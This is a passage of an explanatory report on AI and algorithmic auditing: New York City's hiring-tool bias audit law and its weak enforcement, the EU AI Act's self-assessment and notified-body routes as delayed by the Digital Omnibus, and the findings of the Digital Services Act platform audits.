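The researchers say explicitly that their data can't show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. An employer with no audit on its website might not use a hiring tool at all, or might give the tool's score too little weight for the law to apply. It might also never have heard of the law, still be looking for an auditor, or have commissioned an audit and decided not to publish the result. Or it might have posted the report somewhere that a student could not find in half an hour. Some of these employers are breaking the law and others are not, but an outsider can't tell which.

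Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". If 50 of the 391 employers used covered tools, 18 reports would mean that about a third of them had complied, but if 300 did, the rate would be 6%. Nobody outside the companies knows how many used them. Some of the 18 may not have been legally required to publish an audit and may have done so out of caution. One posted an audit with a long disclaimer saying that its tool was not covered.

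The employers' own answers helped only a little. Of the 26 that completed the survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One of the other three said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. That company changed its practice to comply, but whether its applicants are better off depends on how its recruiters choose candidates.

The discretion that makes the law hard to study also makes it hard to enforce. An applicant who suspects a violation would need to know how much weight the employer gave the score. The researchers would prefer the law to cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, whatever the employer says about its use. They also want a central public register of audits. Employers would lose some flexibility, and some tools with little influence on decisions would need an audit, but outsiders could tell who was covered.

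### Did the published audits show bias?

The 18 employers in the Cornell study had posted 13 different reports, because some shared a vendor's audit. The reports contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8. Auditors had left out further results, about 20% of the total, because the groups were too small. Most of the omitted results concerned indigenous groups.

Gerchick and colleagues studied a larger, later collection of audits and found that 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the earlier one counts ratios and this one counts audits. A full audit can contain more than 20 ratios, so even if only a small share of ratios are low, many audits can have at least one. All the low ratios in the later study came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not by sex alone. Some of them probably reflect small groups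 and chance.

Employers with poor results also have a reason not to publish them, so the published figures may not be typical. An employer that finds a ratio of 0.65 can withhold the audit and risk a modest city fine, or publish evidence that could support a much more expensive discrimination claim. One person with experience at a hiring-software company told Groves, "Everybody is scared about putting anything out that's below point eight." The Cornell researchers also knew of an employer that had posted a report with ratios below 0.8 in two areas and later removed it. They couldn't establish why, and the employer may have stopped using the tool.

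In interviews for a related study, people in the audit industry said that many hiring tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of the four-fifths threshold. These people sell audits, and nobody has the data to check their impression. But it is hard to reconcile with nine low ratios in 386, and selective publication would explain the difference.

### What the auditors said

Between June 2023 and January 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the American research institute Data & Society interviewed auditors and others who knew the law. Groves gives the number of interviewees as 17 in one place and 15 in another. The group was small and most of its members had a commercial interest in auditing, but they had seen things that employers don't publish on their websites.

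Auditors found the calculation easy but struggled to get the data. Many employers had no record of applicants' sex or ethnicity, and some took this as proof that they could not be biased. The software vendor often held the data the employer lacked, and one former auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" to get it. Some auditors reported inferring ethnicity and gender from applicants' names, which the city prohibits. One described a client that assumed half of its applicants were women because half of the population is.

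The auditors also disagreed about what their job was. Some firms only prepared clients for an audit, and believed that this barred them from carrying it out. Others audited clients and also offered advice on improving the results. A few offered to certify other firms' audits. The law's definition of independence barely covers combining advice with auditing.

The most useful evidence about the missing reports comes from auditors, who told the interviewers that some clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it, while others were waiting to see whether the city would enforce the law. If those clients kept using a covered tool, they were breaking the law, so at least some of the cases in which the Cornell students found no report were probably non-compliance.

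Groves argues that the penalties were too small, because only about 20 audits were published in a city with some 200,000 employers. That count can't show the penalties were too small, since most of those employers may not use a tool the law covers. The interviews are better evidence for the same conclusion.

Interviewees saw some value in the law. They liked having one standard calculation, and some said the law had led companies to manage their data and AI systems more carefully. One compared it to a first pancake, which is always bad but has to be made before the others.

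### The Comptroller's review

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief financial watchdog, published a review of how DCWP enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read the department's procedures, made test complaints and re-examined work the department had already done. The review called enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper in *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

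DCWP relied mainly on complaints, which often failed to reach it. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's general helpline, 75% were sent to the wrong place. Timko and Schmidt of DCI Consulting report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. DCI carries out bias audits, so it gains from stricter enforcement. DCWP received very few complaints and had not looked into why.

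DCWP had reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, concerning the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and how companies had posted the results. DCWP had made little use of its own investigation procedures or of the city's technology office, which could have supplied expertise.

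These were potential violations that nobody had yet fully investigated. The 32 companies were also an unusual group, because the department had taken their names from the Cornell and ACLU research, so all of them had published something. The review therefore can't show how many employers had used a covered tool and published nothing, which is the more serious violation and the one the city was least able to detect.

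Timko and Schmidt report that the department disputed part of this, saying that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had focused on complaints because its resources were limited. The first point is weak, since a department that receives few complaints and rarely looks for violations would have little evidence either way. The second is more understandable, because finding hidden violations means asking employers, one company at a time, how they weigh a score.

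DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and another in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, closer review of published audits, checks that employers renew them each year, and more use of interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a way of finding violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate fully all the potential violations the Comptroller had found, although it said it might look at some. Employers that disclose nothing therefore still run little risk unless somebody complains.

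The law was still in force in August 2026, according to a briefing from the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). Since the review, the council has also passed *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), which requires a study and a public report on how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees.

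## What checks does the EU AI Act require, and who carries them out?

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, sets requirements that a hiring tool must meet before it goes on sale, but lets the company that built the tool decide whether it meets them. New York City, by contrast, required outsiders to audit hiring tools but set no standard for the tools to meet. Under the EU Act, outside bodies have to check only some of the systems classed as high-risk, mainly biometric systems and AI in products such as medical devices. None of the Act's checks is compulsory yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of July 2026, postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

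### Which systems are high-risk

The Act bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring. For some others, such as chatbots, it mainly requires that people know they are dealing with AI. It imposes almost no duties for most systems, including spam filters. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, and a system can qualify as high-risk in two ways.

An AI system can count as high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs a third-party assessment under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act. These laws cover medical devices, lifts and toys, among other things. Software that reads X-rays would usually count as high-risk for this reason.

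An AI system can also count as high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections. A system that sifts CVs, for example, falls under employment.

A provider (a company that develops a system and puts it on the market) can still conclude that a system in one of the eight areas is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database. Systems that profile people do not qualify for this exemption, and a CV-sifting system almost certainly profiles people. The Act is therefore harder for the vendor of such a system to avoid than New York's law, which an employer can avoid by giving the tool's score less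 weight.

### What a high-risk system must satisfy

The provider of a high-risk system must identify and reduce its risks, keep technical documentation, ensure the system logs its own operation, and give instructions to the "deployers" who use it. People must be able to oversee the system, and it must be suitably accurate, robust and secure. The provider also needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures for design, testing, data and monitoring after sale, with named people responsible for them.

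The main duties on bias concern data. The data used to train and test the system must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The provider must look for biases that are likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take appropriate steps to prevent and reduce them. If the CV-sifting system was trained on ten years of one company's hiring decisions, and most of the people hired were men, its vendor would have to check whether the system had learned to favour men.

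The Act's rules on bias go further than New York's calculation because they cover age and disability, and the causes of bias as well as the results. But they set no numerical threshold. A vendor whose system gives women an impact ratio of 0.70 could argue that its data were "sufficiently representative" and its precautions "appropriate", and the Act alone would not settle whether that was true.

Testing for bias also requires data that companies often don't have. EU data protection law generally forbids them to process "special categories" of personal data, including ethnicity, health and religion. The AI Act makes an exception for finding and correcting bias in high-risk systems, which the Omnibus moved to a new Article 4a (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a copy of the official text). The exception applies only if using such data is strictly necessary and other data,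 including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. The provider must delete the data once it has corrected the bias.

The Omnibus extended the exception to deployers and to the providers of other AI systems, though it doesn't require them to test for anything. The extension to deployers is useful because an employer can create a disparity that the vendor never sees, for instance by setting a very high cut-off score.

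However, one condition is that no other party may receive or access the data. Read literally, this would let a vendor test its system with ethnicity records but not give them to an outside auditor. An auditor working under contract as the vendor's data processor might not count as another party, but the exception still suits in-house testing better than independent auditing.

### The two routes

A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment before it goes on sale. Article 43 of the Act provides for two procedures: internal control and assessment by a notified body.

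Under internal control, the provider does everything itself. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, a law firm's copy of the relevant annex, sets out the steps:

1. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act.
2. It examines its technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements.
3. It verifies that the design process and the plan for monitoring after sale match the documentation.

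The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the system, the same mark used on toys and kettles. No outsider has to examine the system at any stage, so this process is not an audit.

In the other procedure, the provider applies to a notified body of its choice. Under *Annex VII* (Commission edition), this body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, then continues to monitor the management system. It can ask for the training and test data, and must run its own tests if it is not satisfied with the provider's. It can also demand access to the trained model if all other reasonable means have failed. A system that passes gets a certificate, which expires after a few years unless the body renews it.

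| Type of system | Who assesses it | When the duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems | The provider or a notified body, at the provider's choice, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| The other seven areas in Annex III, including hiring, education and credit | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
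| AI in most products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own safety law requires, which may be a notified body or the manufacturer | 2 August 2028 |

The Act therefore doesn't require an outside assessment for most kinds of high-risk system in Annex III. An employer who buys a CV-sifting system, or a university that buys software to mark exams, will have to rely on the vendor's own assessment unless it pays for an audit.

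Under the rule for biometrics, the provider of a facial recognition system must use a notified body while there are no suitable harmonised standards and no substitute from the Commission. Once the standards exist, a provider that follows them can choose to assess itself, so finishing the standards could reduce outside checking. When the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority, a public supervisory authority takes the notified body's place.

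For products, the assessment that the manufacturer already needs also covers the new AI rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Omnibus, states that putting high-risk AI in a product does not automatically require a notified body. Where the product's own law lets the manufacturer self-assess by following harmonised standards, the manufacturer can still do so, provided that standards (or the Commission's substitute) also cover all the AI requirements.

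On either route, a substantial modification requires a new assessment. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that its provider planned and documented at the outset don't require one.

### Harmonised standards

The EU leaves the detailed meaning of words like "appropriate" to its standards organisations, which write "harmonised standards" at the Commission's request. Companies don't have to follow these standards, but if they do, authorities assume that their systems meet the legal requirements the standards cover, unless there is evidence to the contrary. This *presumption of conformity* begins once the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

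The standards are late. In May 2023, the Commission asked two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write them, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, last updated in October 2026). They missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard, on quality management for providers of AI systems, came out in October 2026, while the others were still in development.

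Quality management was a reasonable place to start, since nearly every provider of a high-risk system needs it. But a quality management standard covers how a company organises its work, so it can require the vendor to have a procedure for testing bias, while the acceptable result has to be defined elsewhere. If the standards take too long, the Commission can write its own "common specifications", which have a similar legal effect.

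### The shortage of notified bodies

The Act restricts third-party conformity assessments to designated "notified bodies", with a temporary exception for bodies that already assess products. A national authority has to check each candidate's competence and independence and then notify the Commission and the other member states. Many states had not set up the necessary authorities by the August 2025 deadline. Hanane Taidi of the TIC Council, which represents testing companies, told Euronews (2025) that "Conformity Assessment Bodies cannot be notified" until they do.

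Progress since then seems to have been slow. DEKRA (2026), a German testing company, announced in March that it was the first body accredited to assess biometric systems under the Act. Designation as a notified body is a separate step. Germany's law to implement the Act passed its last parliamentary stage only in July 2026, according to *KI-MIG*, a statement from TÜV-Verband, an association of testing companies. This suggests that few, if any, notified bodies were ready to assess biometric systems by late 2026.

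Notified bodies for medical devices already exist, but they need to show that they can assess AI too. Their association, Team-NB, warned in October 2025 of a shortage of assessors (Taylor, 2025, *Euro Roundup*). After legislators agreed on the Omnibus, Team-NB complained that almost two years had passed "largely unused" when governments could have been setting up designation procedures. Its members earn fees from assessments, but they are well placed to know how long designation takes.

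The Omnibus is meant to speed this up. A body that works under several product laws can make a single application where those laws allow it. Existing product assessors that meet certain conditions can also examine high-risk AI before they have a separate designation, and have until 28 January 2028 to apply for one. According to the preamble, this temporary power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026. If so, it ends about six months before the AI rules for products begin, and bodies that delay applying could lose their authority just as manufacturers need them.

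### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025 (Niestadt, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Parliament passed it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for Annex III systems would have begun.

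Those duties now begin on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. The duties for AI in products begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The Omnibus's preamble attributes the delays to late standards and the slow establishment of national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will begin even if the standards are unfinished.

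The delay lets more systems avoid the high-risk duties, which generally don't apply to systems already on the market when the duties begin. If the vendor launches its CV-sifting system in November 2027, it can sell the same version for years without a conformity assessment, as long as it doesn't change the design significantly. If it launches in January 2028, it needs an assessment first. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if they were already on the market. The original Act had a similar exemption, but with an earlier cutoff. Because software changes often, how many systems stay exempt will largely depend on which updates count as significant.

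The Omnibus also took machinery out of the Act's ordinary high-risk procedure. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery law by August 2028. For other products, it can remove particular AI Act duties where the product's own law gives at least as much protection. But the Omnibus kept the basic division of labour, so providers in seven of the eight Annex III areas will still assess their own systems.

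### General-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, including by red-teaming, and must reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act's preamble allows the testing to be internal or external, so the Act itself does not require an outside evaluator.

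A commitment to use one appears in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts wrote for the Commission and finished in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it and Meta refused. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. There are two exceptions:

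- The developer can show that the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the full process.
- The developer has searched for qualified evaluators in good time and failed to find any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Both exceptions are sensible in principle. Repeating every test on a slightly smaller version of the same model would waste scarce experts' time, and a developer can't hire evaluators if none are available. But the developer first judges whether each exception applies, and it also chooses the evaluators. The main safeguard is that it has to justify its decisions in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Companies also differ a good deal in what they let evaluators see, which is a separate problem.

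A developer can use the code to show compliance with the Act if the Commission has assessed the code as adequate. However, as stated in the Omnibus's preamble, the code does not create a presumption of conformity. Harmonised standards for these models would create one, but in October 2026 the Commission had not yet asked for any, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. Companies that don't sign the code must show compliance in some other way, which need not include external evaluation.

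The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself, either when a developer's documents are not enough to establish compliance or to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It can request access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. The regulator then chooses the evaluator, which removes one of the main doubts about audits that companies commission.

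These powers became enforceable on 2 August 2026. The Commission can restrict a model's access to the market and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But the unit responsible for evaluations reportedly had only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A team of that size can investigate a few models closely, but it can't routinely repeat the tests of every leading developer.

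The Omnibus gave the office further powers over certain AI systems, as distinct from models. These are mainly systems whose provider also built the underlying model, and AI within the largest online platforms, which already undergo yearly audits under another EU law. For these systems, the office can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and appoint independent auditors. If one of them is high-risk and needs a third-party assessment, the Commission is responsible for the assessment but must delegate it to a notified body, which the provider pays.

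### Is self-assessment enough?

In 2022, Mökander and a different group of co-authors viewed the draft Act favourably, arguing that it amounted to a plan for an EU-wide system of AI auditing, though it used other words. Systems would undergo conformity assessments before sale and monitoring afterwards, and public authorities would supervise both. But the group also wanted clearer criteria and stronger safeguards around internal checks, so they disagreed with the Act's critics less than it first appears.

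Lilian Edwards, a British legal scholar, was more critical in a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute the same year. The Act's method comes from product safety, where a manufacturer can measure whether a kettle overheats. Whether a hiring system treats people fairly is partly a question of rights and values, and the Act leaves the provider to answer it with help from technical standards. The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius had objected in 2021 that private standards bodies would make many of the important decisions, with little input from the public or civil society.

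The Act's preamble gives a practical reason for self-assessment. Professional certifiers have experience of product safety, but the risks in areas such as hiring are different. The preamble therefore limits third-party assessment "at least in an initial phase". The Commission can later require assessment by notified bodies in the other seven areas, but it must first consider how well internal control is working and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

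The shortage of assessors is a strong reason not to require outside assessments of every system in 2027, but a weaker reason to require none. The Act could have started with a small group, such as systems that decide on public benefits, or with random checks of self-assessed systems. The Commission will also struggle to find out how well internal control works unless somebody independent re-examines a sample of the results.

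Companies object mainly to the cost and to having to comply before the standards exist. The second objection is fair, and it was largely accepted in the Omnibus. A small vendor that guesses what "appropriate" accuracy means may have to redo the work when a standard appears. Vendors need the documentation and the quality management system with or without an outside check, so the cost of that check should be counted separately. In its 2021 proposal, before any standard existed, the Commission estimated that verification would cost €3,000 to €7,500 for a system worth about €170,000.

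The lack of standards also weakens the critics' case, because a notified body would have no agreed measure of bias either, though it might catch a vendor that had never tested for bias. Testing companies still want more outside checks. The TÜV-Verband, whose members would be paid to carry them out, has called for independent bodies to examine powerful models before release.

Defenders of the Act also point to enforcement after a system is sold. National authorities will be able to demand a provider's documents, training data and, in some circumstances, source code. They can order a system off the market, and fines for breaching the high-risk duties reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A vendor that expects an inspection has good reason to assess itself honestly. That incentive depends on authorities looking for violations without waiting for complaints, which New York's mostly didn't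 do. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission was already facing criticism in October 2026 over the pace and resourcing of its own enforcement.

Complaints may be rare in Europe too. A rejected applicant will be able to look up the CV-sifting system in the EU database and find the vendor's declaration that it conforms to the Act. The vendor doesn't have to publish the test results behind the declaration, so the applicant will see less about bias than applicants were meant to see under New York's law.

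## What have the EU's yearly audits of large online platforms shown?

Since 2023, the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has required the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. The DSA deals with matters such as illegal content, advertising and child safety, but the services it covers use AI to recommend videos, select adverts, remove posts and estimate users' ages. Auditors have completed two rounds and part of a third, while the AI Act's compulsory checks on high-risk systems have yet to begin.

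So far, the auditors have found many missed deadlines and gaps in paperwork. They have said much less about how the algorithms behave, and they have often given no conclusion on matters the European Commission was investigating.

### How the audits work

The duty applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population, once the Commission has designated them. They include Facebook, TikTok, AliExpress, Wikipedia and Pornhub. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until the end of December 2026 to meet the extra duties (Telecompaper, *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*), so the first audit report on ChatGPT should be due about a year later.

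Article 37 of the Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, lets the company choose its auditor but sets conditions:

- The auditor must not have sold the company other services related to the audit in the previous 12 months, and must not do so for 12 months afterwards.
- It cannot audit the same company for more than ten years in a row.
- Its fee cannot depend on the result.
- The company must give it access to all relevant data and premises.

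The auditor then works through the company's duties one by one. Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes* counts 178 of them in the first round. Some are narrow, such as publishing a contact address. The most open-ended, in Articles 34 and 35, require the company to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of its service, such as harm to elections or children.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2023) sets the rules for how the audits are done. Auditors must reach reasonable assurance, the higher of the two levels that accountants use. For each duty, they conclude "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", or explain why they could not reach a conclusion. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

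A company that gets anything less than a positive opinion has one month to adopt an "audit implementation report" setting out how it will respond to the auditor's recommendations. It can reject them, but it must give reasons and describe any other steps it has taken to fix the problems the auditor found.

### Whose definition of "promptly"?

Many of the duties use words such as "timely" and "promptly", which auditors have to turn into something measurable. Under the delegated regulation, they base their criteria on the company's own benchmarks. Facebook, for example, defines a "timely" response to a user's complaint as one within 72 hours. If Facebook meets that target but its auditor thinks 72 hours is too slow, the regulation's preamble indicates that the conclusion should still be "positive with comments".

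The legal scholar Daniel Holznagel read most of the first round's reports. EY, which audited Facebook, had agreed with Facebook's owner, Meta, not to give opinions on legal interpretation. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found no place where EY told Meta that its reading of the law was inadequate. He argues that auditors may use a company's metrics but must interpret the law themselves, because the Act tells them to assess compliance with the law. This reading of the Act is natural, but the Commission's preamble makes it harder for auditors to follow.

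The reports at least made the benchmarks public, so outsiders can now argue about whether they are too lenient. For example, Facebook starts to suspend people who "frequently" post illegal content after seven infringements in a year, and the first suspension lasts 24 hours.

### The results of the first two rounds

Nineteen services published audit reports in late 2024. Three of the "Big Four" accounting firms (EY, Deloitte and KPMG) carried out 17 of the audits. A year later there were 23 reports, though the marketplace Temu and the pornography site XNXX had not published theirs by December 2025.

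KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counts negative overall opinions for 16 of 19 services in the first round and 19 of 23 in the second. KPMG is partly describing its own work, but anyone can check its counts against the published reports. The counts don't show how many duties each company failed, because failing one duty out of 178 leads to the same overall opinion as failing 50.

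The conclusions on individual duties are more informative. Between the two rounds, the positive share rose from 72% to 79%, "positive with comments" fell from 17% to 15%, and negative fell from 11% to 6%. These percentages appear to leave out every case in which the auditor reached no conclusion. The results for particular duties in the second round do include those cases:

| Duty (article of the DSA) | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
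|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people what happened to content they reported, and how to appeal (16.5) | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
| Protect minors (28.1) | 52% | 24% | 10% | 14% |
| Assess systemic risks (34.1) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce systemic risks (35.1) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| Offer recommendations that don't rely on profiling (38.1) | 77% | 18% | 0% | 5% |
| Give researchers access to public data (40.12) | 67% | 10% | 0% | 24% |

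Auditors were most willing to fail companies on duties where a breach was easy to see, such as a notice that arrived late or left out the right to appeal. On systemic risks, they mostly asked for better documentation. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, found the same in the first round of audits. For example, auditors recommended clearer policies on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment, without saying whether any particular feature should have had one.

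It is hard to tell from the audit results which platforms are better run. Wikipedia had no negative conclusions in the first round, but 23% of its conclusions in the second were negative, the highest share of any service. Stripchat, a pornographic video-chat site, received only positive conclusions. The auditors of these two services gave one conclusion for each article of the Act, and KPMG applied that conclusion to every duty within the article, so a single failure could count several times.

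### How closely did auditors look at the algorithms?

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared the first-round audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok on three sets of duties that depend on algorithms. One set requires platforms to let users change how the service recommends content to them.

EY compared YouTube's recommendations before and after changing the settings and concluded that the settings affected them, but did not report by how much. For Facebook and Instagram, EY checked that the option existed and was easy to reach. KPMG said it could not get enough evidence to tell whether TikTok's options had worked throughout the year, because the system had kept changing.

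TikTok received the negative conclusion, but YouTube's and Meta's systems also change constantly, so the difference may be due more to KPMG's candour about the limits of its evidence than to anything TikTok did. If such candour leads to worse results for clients, auditors have a reason to be less candid.

The audits of advertising to children had a similar weakness. Platforms may not show a user adverts based on profiling if they know "with reasonable certainty" that the user is under 18. Meta's auditors took this to mean that the user had stated an age under 18. Meta shows no adverts to users it identifies as minors, which is stricter than the law requires, but a 13-year-old who claims to be 20 would not benefit. YouTube's auditors said they had checked that it sorted adults from minors with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no figure.

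In its report on YouTube, EY also declined to give "any form of assurance" about how algorithms were designed, run or monitored, because they can be biased or behave in unintended ways. KPMG and Deloitte used similar wording. Holznagel calls this disclaimer a white flag, since the possibility of bias or unintended behaviour is a reason to test an algorithm. The lack of assurance is partly due to the delegated regulation, which requires such tests only when an auditor has "reasonable doubts" or considers them necessary.

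Solarova and colleagues, who specialise in testing algorithms from outside, want auditors to use simulated accounts. An auditor could create accounts for a 15-year-old and a 25-year-old, have both watch the same football videos, and check whether the platform then shows football adverts to the younger one. Such tests can show that a platform's description of its system is wrong. In earlier research, TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as its reason for recommending 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything.

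Tests with simulated accounts also have problems, because small choices about how long an account stays online can change the result. The researchers saw only the public versions of the audit reports, and the confidential ones may describe more thorough tests. In the second round, KPMG found no negative conclusions on recommender systems, and auditors generally examined results as well as the companies' internal controls. This may be progress, but it isn't possible to tell from the percentages alone whether the platforms improved or the tests were easy to pass.

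### Audits and the Commission's own findings

The Commission enforces the DSA against the largest services, but its decisions provide little check on the auditors because there are few audit conclusions to compare them with. In the first round, EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties and KPMG gave none on six of TikTok's, because the Commission was already investigating compliance with them.

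The auditors stayed silent about the duties where there was most reason to suspect a breach, reasoning that the Commission might hold important evidence they had not seen. The European Contact Group, an industry body whose members include EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, recommends this approach. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them, an understandable fear. Holznagel finds no basis in the Act for this silence, and EY itself said that Facebook had cooperated fully.

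Auditors had reached no conclusion on many of the faults that the Commission later alleged. In October 2025, it preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram made it too hard to report illegal content and to challenge moderation decisions, and that Meta and TikTok gave researchers inadequate access to public data. The first-round auditors of Facebook and TikTok had not reached a conclusion on these subjects.

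The Commission's fines under the Act totalled €870 million by December 2026, according to Scott (2026), in *EU’s Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise*. It had fined three companies:

- **AliExpress, €550 million,** in a case about illegal, unsafe and counterfeit products. In the first round, KPMG had given no conclusion on how AliExpress assessed and reduced its risks.
- **Temu, about €200 million.** It had published no audit report by December 2025.
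- **X, €120 million,** in December 2025, for misleading "verified" badges, an inadequate public record of its adverts and obstacles to researchers. X's latest auditor had given no conclusion on duties under investigation.

X is the most revealing case because its first auditor, FTI Consulting, went against the industry's advice and gave conclusions on duties that the Commission was investigating. FTI was also the only first-round auditor to give a negative conclusion on systemic risks. It found, for example, that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system affected those risks. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations, arguing in part that the Commission might disagree with FTI.

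X then replaced FTI with BDO, which gave no conclusion where the Commission was investigating. As a result, X had no negative conclusions in the second round, and its totals appeared to improve without it having to fix what FTI had criticised. The Act permits a change of auditor, and X may have had other reasons for it.

BDO gave X a negative overall opinion, which KPMG attributes to the number of investigations into the platform. EY responded to investigations into Facebook and Instagram by giving no overall opinion on either. Readers can't tell from either approach whether the company obeyed the law.

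It is also too early to say whether FTI was right about X's systemic risks, because the Commission had not ruled on them when Albert wrote in December 2025. A ruling that agreed with FTI would be weaker confirmation than it appears, since the Commission receives the audit reports and can draw on them. So far it does not seem to have depended on them. It opened its case against X in December 2023, before the first audits were finished, and KPMG traces 15 investigations to the Commission's own requests for information.

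The third round was still coming out in early December 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that FTI, which also audits Pornhub, found that the site had failed to protect minors for the second year running. EU officials, who broadly agree with the auditor, had urged Pornhub to verify the age of all its users. Pornhub again refused, arguing that this would threaten adults' privacy and drive people to less safe sites.

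### Researchers as a second check

Article 40 of the Act gives researchers who study systemic risks in the EU a right to data from the same companies. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, describes two routes. A researcher who meets certain criteria can ask a platform directly for data that is already public, such as a searchable collection of posts. For other data, a national regulator must first vet the researcher.

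Researchers choose their own questions and have no contract with the platform. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, reserve the term "third-party audit" for audits by people without such a contract, and class audits by firms like EY as second-party. They want the DSA's access for researchers extended to journalists and campaign groups, and criticise the AI Act for giving researchers no similar access.

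The vetted route is too new to have shown much. Its detailed rules took effect only on 29 October 2025, and KPMG found no requests during the period the second-round audits covered. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) reports that legal, technical and organisational barriers still hinder research. The route for public data is older, and part of the fine against X was for how it handled this route. Yet no auditor gave a negative conclusion on the duty to provide access to public data in the second round, and for about a quarter of the services the auditors gave no conclusion on it.

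Researchers can't replace auditors, because they don't have to examine every platform every year and have no general right to enter a platform's offices or question its staff. But the two can help each other. The delegated regulation lets auditors use vetted researchers' published work as evidence, so a study showing that a platform gave false explanations could lead an auditor to test claims it would otherwise have accepted. On 4 December 2026, the Commission opened a six-week consultation on how well the DSA is working, including what part outside groups should play in enforcing it.

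## Why does the UK rely on a market for assurance instead of compulsory audits?

The UK has no general law requiring companies to commission audits of their AI systems. Since 2021 the government has instead tried to build an industry that sells such audits, expecting companies to buy them because customers, investors and insurers will want evidence that the systems work. It hopes the industry will speed up the adoption of AI and create jobs in a country that already has many accountants, lawyers and testing firms. In 2026 ministers gave another reason, that a British law on the most powerful models might lead to the country losing access to them.

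### Four policy documents

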